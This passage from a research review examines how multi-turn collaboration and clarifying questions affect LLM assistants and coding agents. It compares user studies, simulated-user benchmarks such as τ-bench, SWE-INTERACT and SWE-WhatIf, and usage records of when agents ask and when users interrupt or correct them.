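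The workers also found CollabLLM more engaging (63.8% rated it highly, against 42.6% for Llama) and finished 10.4% sooner with it, saving about three minutes in sessions that averaged 28. They were 15.6% faster with CollabLLM than with a Llama that had been prompted to ask questions but lacked CollabLLM's training. These figures imply that the prompt made sessions about 6% longer than with ordinary Llama.

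Repeated questions were a common fault. One worker complained that the Llama model with the instruction asked "the same questions over and over", and a CollabLLM user had to repeat information. This fault is easy to miss in simulation unless the score includes conversation length, because a simulated user will answer the same question repeatedly without complaint. Other users liked being questioned, and one said CollabLLM made them think of "things you never thought of".

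Every group had to continue for at least eight turns, even if a worker was happy with the first draft. The study therefore compares ways of conversing and can't show whether a conversation works better than a single pass. Nobody wrote code, and the workers rated their own documents.

### Working with an agent or leaving it alone

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) came closer to comparing single-turn with multi-turn work. In 150 sessions, 99 people worked with an agent based on GPT-4o to plan a trip, write the "related work" section of a research paper or analyse a table of data. The agent could work on the task, send a message or wait. Users then compared the joint result with the work of an agent that had received only the opening request.

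| Task | Joint result preferred (%) | 95% confidence interval | Satisfaction with the collaboration (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel plan | 86 | 76–96 | 3.78 |
| Data analysis | 74 | 62–86 | 4.06 |
| Related work | 66 | 53–79 | 3.06 |

People clearly preferred the joint results, but missing details are only one possible reason. People also did some of the work themselves, with searches, edits and other direct work on the task making up between 21% and 32% of their actions. The rest were messages to the agent. Data analysis is the closest of the three tasks to programming, because the agent wrote and ran code. In that task, people mainly contributed new questions about the data, so they may have preferred the joint analysis because it addressed more questions.

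Satisfaction was lowest for related work. Users often knew the field and had firm views about how to organize the papers, so they had to direct the agent step by step. This can be tedious even when the conversation improves the result.

Shao and colleagues also ran the same kind of agent with a simulated user. This pair finished 74% of the travel plans within 30 steps, compared with 87% for an agent working alone. Real users made sure that every task was finished. The simulation was a better guide to the types of error that occurred with real users than to the completion rate. The researchers sorted the errors in 150 real and 150 simulated sessions into 26 types, and the types common in one set were mostly common in the other (a rank correlation of 0.80). Communication failures, such as ignoring a message or not reporting progress, affected 65% of the real sessions and 80% of the simulated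 ones.

### Programmers whose assistant asks first

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a controlled study of 14 programmers that compared Aporia, an assistant that asks design questions before it writes code, with Anthropic's Claude Code. Both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each participant spent 25 minutes on a task with each assistant, changing a web application for managing an academic conference. One task was to decide who may see which parts of a submitted paper.

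Aporia shows five yes-or-no questions at a time, keeps the answers in a list the programmer can edit, and turns each decision into tests. Claude Code usually presents a written plan for approval and only occasionally asks questions. Programmers made about three times as many design decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code, without reporting more mental effort.

After each task, the participants described from memory what their program did, and the researchers checked the descriptions against the code. One participant wrote that unrelated users "can see nothing", but anyone could open the PDF. On average, 12.1% of the rules participants described contradicted their code when they used Claude Code, compared with 4.7% when they used Aporia. The paper reports a 79% reduction, estimated with a statistical model, while the two averages imply a reduction of about 61%.

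The study also illustrates a weakness of stating assumptions instead of asking. Claude Code's plans contained its design decisions, but participants could approve a plan without noticing them. Seven of the 14 began to doubt their design only when they had to describe it in the survey afterwards, and one of them admitted they had not been "careful enough to approve the plan". No one had such doubts after using Aporia. Questions don't guarantee attention either, since another participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of them.

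These results concern whether programmers knew what their code did, not whether the code was better. Aporia's list of decisions and its tests may have helped as much as its questions. The researchers also chose tasks with many open design choices, which favors an assistant that asks. Roughly in line with value-of-information reasoning, many participants said they would want this approach when they were unsure what they wanted or the task was critical, but would prefer an ordinary agent for small edits and clear goals.

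*Curiosity by Design* (2025) presents an assistant that detects vague requests and asks about them before answering. In user studies, programmers strongly preferred it to ordinary models. This preference, like that of the designers who tried the *Sketch2Code* agent, does not show that asking questions improved the output.

### How simulated users differ from people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent's score changes when simulated users replace people. They had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests such as changing a flight or returning an order. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with some of them.

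The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. A real customer might open with "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah", while a simulated one gives a full name, an email address, an order number and a date. Short messages made up 29% of people's messages but only 1% of GPT-4o's. People were also more likely to blame the agent when something went wrong.

More capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to people, the best simulated user scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. In a small test, giving GPT-5-mini a more human persona based on these findings made some of its habits more realistic but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

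Many of the coding experiments forbid the simulated user to volunteer details, which removes one of these advantages, but the simulated user still gives patient and mostly accurate answers. As a rough guide, if the largest gap in the customer-service study, 14 points, applied to ColBench, GPT-4o's gain from conversation would shrink from 24 points to 10. Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to coding, and no one has repeated ColBench with people.

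Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. Changing only the model that played the customer moved a GPT-4o agent's success rate between 67.0% and 75.9% on τ-bench's shopping tasks. They then gave 18 tasks to people in four countries. The tasks included three at each of six difficulty levels, from zero to five successes in five attempts with a simulated user, so the simulated average was 50% by design. With participants in the United States, the agent averaged 45.2%.

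The averages are close because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On tasks that the agent had always failed with the simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Part of the first difference would appear even if simulated users behaved exactly like people. If the agent can solve a task one time in five, it has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row (0.8^5), which would put the task in the hardest group. This doesn't explain the drop on the 60% tasks, although that result depends on only three tasks.

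The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). An average over real users can therefore hide large differences between groups. The simulated user was also a less accurate stand-in for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

A simulated user can make a task harder without being more realistic. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model specifically to imitate users. When it played the user in coding and mathematics conversations, GPT-4o's score fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. They attribute the fall to the model's greater realism. But in the customer-service study, the same model resembled people less than most general-purpose models did, and it sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues think agents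 did badly with specialized models like this one because those models had trouble following instructions. A similar problem may explain the fall in GPT-4o's score.

### Requests that arise during the work

The participants in both customer-service studies followed written instructions, so they had fixed goals, as simulated users do. Those studies can't show what happens when people work out what they want as they go. In the Aporia study, for example, one programmer would normally have rejected a limit of three reviewers per paper, but accepted it after seeing that the existing code already imposed one. A simulated user with a reference artifact that lacked the limit would have rejected it.

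Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, looked for such requests in recordings of developers using coding agents. For each recording, they had language models list what the developer wanted and what had prompted each request. In 23 of 58 tasks, the developer made at least one request only because of something that happened during the work, such as a failing test. The share may be lower in ordinary use, because they selected sessions in which the developer had objected to something.

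Users change the whole goal less often. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. Users redirected the goal partway through in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, and in 8.0% of the others. The most common type of user kept the same goal and corrected the details. It is therefore a fair simplification to assume that the overall goal stays fixed, but not that the first message contains every request.

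Kim and colleagues tested what happens when a simulated user has such a list. They replayed 89 recorded tasks with new coding agents and four kinds of simulated user. The "goal-prompted" user receives everything the developer wanted. The one from *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark for long coding sessions, plays a terse colleague who reveals one requirement at a time. The one from *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark built from real sessions, follows a script of the developer's messages and the conditions for sending each one. Kim and colleagues' version makes a request only once the circumstances that prompted it in the recording arise in the replay. The table shows the percentage of replays in which each simulated user made each kind of error at least once.

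| Simulated user | Asked too early | Asked for work the developer never requested | Let the agent carry on where the developer stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-prompted | 77.5 | 64.0 | 1.7 |
| *SWE-INTERACT* | 53.4 | 70.2 | 3.4 |
| *SWE-Together* | 12.9 | 44.9 | 96.1 |
| Kim and colleagues | 33.1 | 52.2 | 5.6 |

The goal-prompted user tended to state everything in its first messages. This hardly matters for a tokenizer, but it removes the difficulty from tasks where the developer discovered a requirement halfway through. The script had no suitable message when a new agent did something the original agent had not, so the simulated user accepted the work or told the agent to continue, sometimes when a person would have objected. Even so, according to *SWE-Together*, human annotators could not reliably tell its simulated sessions from real ones.

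These errors can hide differences between agents. Kim and colleagues ran each task with one agent that avoided the actions the developer had disliked and another that repeated them. They compared the two on a score that takes the user's effort into account:

score = share of goals met × (messages the real user sent + 1) ÷ (messages the simulated user sent + 1)

Neither count includes the opening request. The considerate agent should usually win because it gives the user less to correct. With Kim and colleagues' simulated user, it won 66% of the comparisons. With the other three, it won 51% to 56%, which is not distinguishable from chance.

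The kind of user can also change which model looks best. Kim and colleagues compared five models on the 58 tasks. GPT-6 Sol came first on the tasks where no request depended on events during the work, and fourth on the rest. It also came first when the opening request was detailed, but Claude Opus 5.5 came first when the request was brief. Small differences in rank mean little because each model ran only once per task.

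Comments on a model's work don't necessarily prevent the losses that Laban and colleagues found when details arrive late. In *SWE-INTERACT*, the simulated user inspects the agent's files and criticizes them as it reveals the requirements, but the strongest models solved only about half as many tasks as they did from the original instructions. However, this user may be harder to satisfy than a real one. In Kim and colleagues' replays, a version of it asked for unnecessary work, such as rerunning the checks, in 70% of cases.

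Kim and colleagues also had 16 people read replays in which a simulated version of themselves used a coding agent. The participants marked 49% of the messages as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as unlike them. The simulated user still can't make a request that the person didn't make in the recording, or open a file and fix a line itself, as a developer might do instead of explaining the problem.

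### Coding conversations in the wild

Records of ordinary use avoid these problems because the users are real and want the result. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) analyzed 66,371 coding conversations from two public collections of chats. After the researchers split long chats by topic, about 71% of the conversations consisted of a single request and reply. A chat may end after one reply because the program worked or because the user gave up.

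The paper examines 378 of the longer conversations in detail. In 76% of these, the model failed to follow at least one instruction. As conversations grew longer, satisfaction fell and the share of requests about fixing bugs rose, from 12% to 15% in conversations of two to four turns to about 26% in conversations of five. The paper reports a peak of 71% in conversations of 14 turns, but that equals 10 requests out of 14, so it may come from a single conversation.

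This doesn't mean that extra turns make users unhappy, because bad results lengthen conversations. A user whose first program crashes has to ask for a repair, while one whose program works has no reason to continue. Long conversations could also cause bad results, through the mistakes that Laban and colleagues observed in controlled tests, but these records can't separate the two effects.

Zhang and colleagues used a language model to estimate users' satisfaction from the text instead of asking the users, and people checked a sample of its ratings. Many of the conversations involve models as old as GPT-3.5, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current assistants.

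### How often coding agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The table lists the most common reasons for these stops and interruptions. Claude itself assigned the reasons, using a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.

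| Why Claude Code stopped | Share (%) | Why users interrupted | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35 | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32 |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21 | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17 |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13 | They had enough help to continue alone | 7 |
| To request passwords or other access | 12 | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7 |
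| To get approval before acting | 11 | To change the requirements | 5 |

Only 13% of the agent's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, though asking the user to choose between approaches can also reveal what they want. Nearly a third of users' interruptions supplied context or corrections. An earlier question might have prevented some of these interruptions, but only if the agent had known what to ask.

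Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same. It describes this as a safety property, because an agent that recognizes its own uncertainty gives people a chance to step in. It also cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

In *SWE-chat*, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. Baumann and colleagues note that their figure for questions is much lower than Anthropic's. The two studies may count different things, since Anthropic's list of stops includes requests for passwords and test results. They also cover different users, since *SWE-chat* studied open-source developers who chose to publish their sessions, while Anthropic drew on Claude Code's users in general. The lower figure is consistent with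 the tests in which agents seldom asked unless firmly instructed to.

Users objected to the result, reported a failure or asked for a change after about 46% of their prompts. These corrections, made after the agent had finished a turn, were roughly 15 times as common as questions from the agent and also far more common than interruptions. Most of the multi-turn collaboration in these sessions is feedback on drafts, whereas most experiments on code examine the use of questions. Some corrections concern ordinary bugs rather than details missing from the prompt. Corrections also don't mean that a session failed, since a language model rated 87.5% of the sessions at 50 or higher on a 100-point scale of success.

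Users seem to rely more on correcting the agent as they gain experience. According to Anthropic, new users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They apparently let the agent start and step in when they see something wrong. This works best for mistakes that are visible while the agent is working.

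None of these records show whether asking more questions would reduce corrections. Agents ask more questions on difficult tasks, which also go wrong more often, so a simple comparison could make questions look harmful. Users who welcome questions may also write better requests or check the code more carefully. Baumann and colleagues face a similar problem in interpreting how much of the agent's code developers keep. When the agent wrote nearly all the code, 65% of what it produced ended up in the project, compared with 56% when developers wrote part of it. The agent's work may have been better, or the developers may have checked it less.

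A developer of coding agents could test the effect of asking more questions by randomly giving some users a version that does so and comparing how many corrections users in each group make, how long they spend and how much of the code they keep. The developer would also have to follow the code for some time after the session, because users won't correct a wrong assumption they haven't noticed.
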